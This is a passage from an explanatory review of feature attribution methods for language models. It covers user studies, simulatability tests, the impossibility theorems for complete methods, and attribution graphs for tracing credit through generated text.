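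Students gave seven more correct answers with plain gradient-times-input than with plain erasure, and eight more with contrastive gradient-times-input than with contrastive erasure. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but they provide no evidence that erasure's extra computation helped the students. The study tested whether a heat map helps people guess the prediction it explains, but not whether they learned anything about GPT-2 that would help with new sentences.

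### Later studies

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, gave 18 computer science undergraduates an interactive tool for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. One page showed heat maps from gradients, integrated gradients or erasure, with an explanation written by another AI model. The students gave the heat map a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study. They answered at least 95% of the comprehension questions correctly on average, but the study had no comparison group without explanations. The written explanations also contained errors. An automatic check failed to confirm 9 of 68 claims about the gradient heat maps and 5 of 61 about integrated gradients.

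Scoring groups of words may be more helpful than scoring single words. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets people choose which words to group into phrases before it computes Shapley values. Four experts compared the results with explanations from two automatic methods and preferred the human-chosen groups 64% of the time. The study was small and did not test whether the ​groups helped the experts understand the predictions.

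*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether explanations help predict a model's answers, but used GPT-5-mini in place of people. GPT-5-mini received a model's answer to one question about a passage and had to predict the model's answer to another. Naming the highest-scoring word changed GPT-5-mini's accuracy by −1.1 to +0.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Quoting the highest-scoring sentence raised accuracy by 9.9 to 16.9 points. The scores came from altering the text and measuring the change in output, so the study doesn't cover gradient methods.

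A language model is a questionable substitute for a human reader because it can solve the task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers that were wrong half the time. On several datasets, the language models predicted correctly more than 70% of the time when given only the task description and class names. Adding explanations, including attribution scores, made little difference. The improvement from quoted sentences may therefore come partly from help with the reading task rather than insight into the model.

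### Questions that the scores can't settle

Some misreadings are unavoidable because the scores don't contain the information the reader wants. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. "Linear" here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.

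We can't tell from a complete method's score alone whether increasing one input slightly would raise or lower the output. For example, the function in the misreading above, f(c) = 4c − 3c², falls at c = 1, while f(c) = c rises there. Both go from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so any complete method gives both a score of 1.

The theorem extends this to any pair of behaviours near the input. Let p be a rule's lowest probability of a correct answer among the models where the output rises, and q its lowest among those where the output falls. Then

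p + q ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 + 0. In this sense the scores can do no better than guessing.

Two conditions are necessary. First, the baseline must lie outside the range of changes we are asking about, and the input must be able to vary continuously within that range. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition, but a set containing only linear models doesn't.

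The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't rule out useful scores for the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables or images. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. The experiments didn't include language models.

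Plain gradients aren't complete, and for small enough changes to the input they can always distinguish an output that responds clearly from one that barely responds. This supports gradient norm as a measure of sensitivity to very small changes, but not to replacing one word with another.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then testing the model directly. To see whether replacing "dog" with "cat" would change the prediction, we can run the changed prompt. Broader questions can need many more runs. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs, even with a known limit on how fast the output can change.

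In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) replies that the theorem assumes a fixed question, and fixing the question is harder for a model that writes text. Nguyen also argues that the theorem doesn't cover integrated gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward networks. The choice of networks can switch abruptly along the path from the baseline, and the gradients miss these jumps. With 200 steps, the median gap between the scores' total and the actual change was 47%, and holding the choice of networks fixed reduced it to 17%. Even if the theorem doesn't apply because the scores aren't complete, that isn't evidence that they can answer the question.

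### Explaining a whole answer

When a model writes several words, each one is an output and then becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen says an explanation should therefore specify the score being explained, what stays fixed, which output it concerns, how the model generates text, and which tokens can receive credit.

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of it may go to "Le chien est", which helps predict the next French word. If only the prompt can receive credit, "black" should stand out. Concluding that the prompt didn't matter because the model's own words have high scores is a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

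Nguyen applied integrated gradients to short answers from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Across 120 questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total absolute score and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Nguyen then gave the earlier words a baseline equal to their real embeddings, which fixes their scores at zero. This also changed how the prompt tokens ranked by score, and the rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63.

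Switching from log-probability to probability changed the ranking even more, with a correlation of 0.47. The switch never reorders gradient norm or gradient-times-input scores for a single prediction. But integrated gradients averages gradients along a path where the target's probability changes, so the switch weights some points on the path more than others.

If a model copies a number from the prompt into its working and later uses the copy, the prompt's direct effect on the final answer may be small. Scoring only the prompt's words, and adding up their scores for each word of the final answer, misses the prompt's indirect effect through the copy.

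Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace such routes in three steps:

1. Score all the earlier tokens or sentences for each one that the model generates.
2. Set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1.
3. Pass the credit given to generated text back to whatever produced it, until it reaches the prompt.

Suppose a model reads sentences A and B, writes a step of working, and then answers. The working gets 0.8 of its score from A and 0.2 from B. The answer gets 0.1 from A, 0.3 from B and 0.6 from the working. Including the share that passes through the working, A's total is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and B's is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, so A ranks above B even though B's direct score is higher.

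Walker and Ewetz tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, using integrated gradients, a form of erasure and three other methods. They added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and measured the share of necessary sentences that received roughly equal credit. On the smaller Llama model, the graph raised this share from 0.24 to 0.42 for erasure and from 0.55 to 0.64 for integrated gradients. The share rose in 17 of 20 combinations of method and model. Evenly spread scores do better on this measure, but a model may not rely equally on every sentence. The graph also did better in all 80 of the main removal tests, which don't assume equal reliance.

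Setting negative scores to zero discards evidence against a word, such as the instruction to avoid commas in the earlier itinerary example. It would also remove every negative gradient-times-input score, though Walker and Ewetz didn't test either those scores or gradient norm.

Multiplying the shares also assumes that whatever led the model to produce a word also made that word useful for later predictions. Suppose GPT-2 writes "barking" and then "at". The word "from" may have determined the "-ing" ending, while "at" depends on the meaning of "bark". The graph would still give "from" some of the credit for "at".
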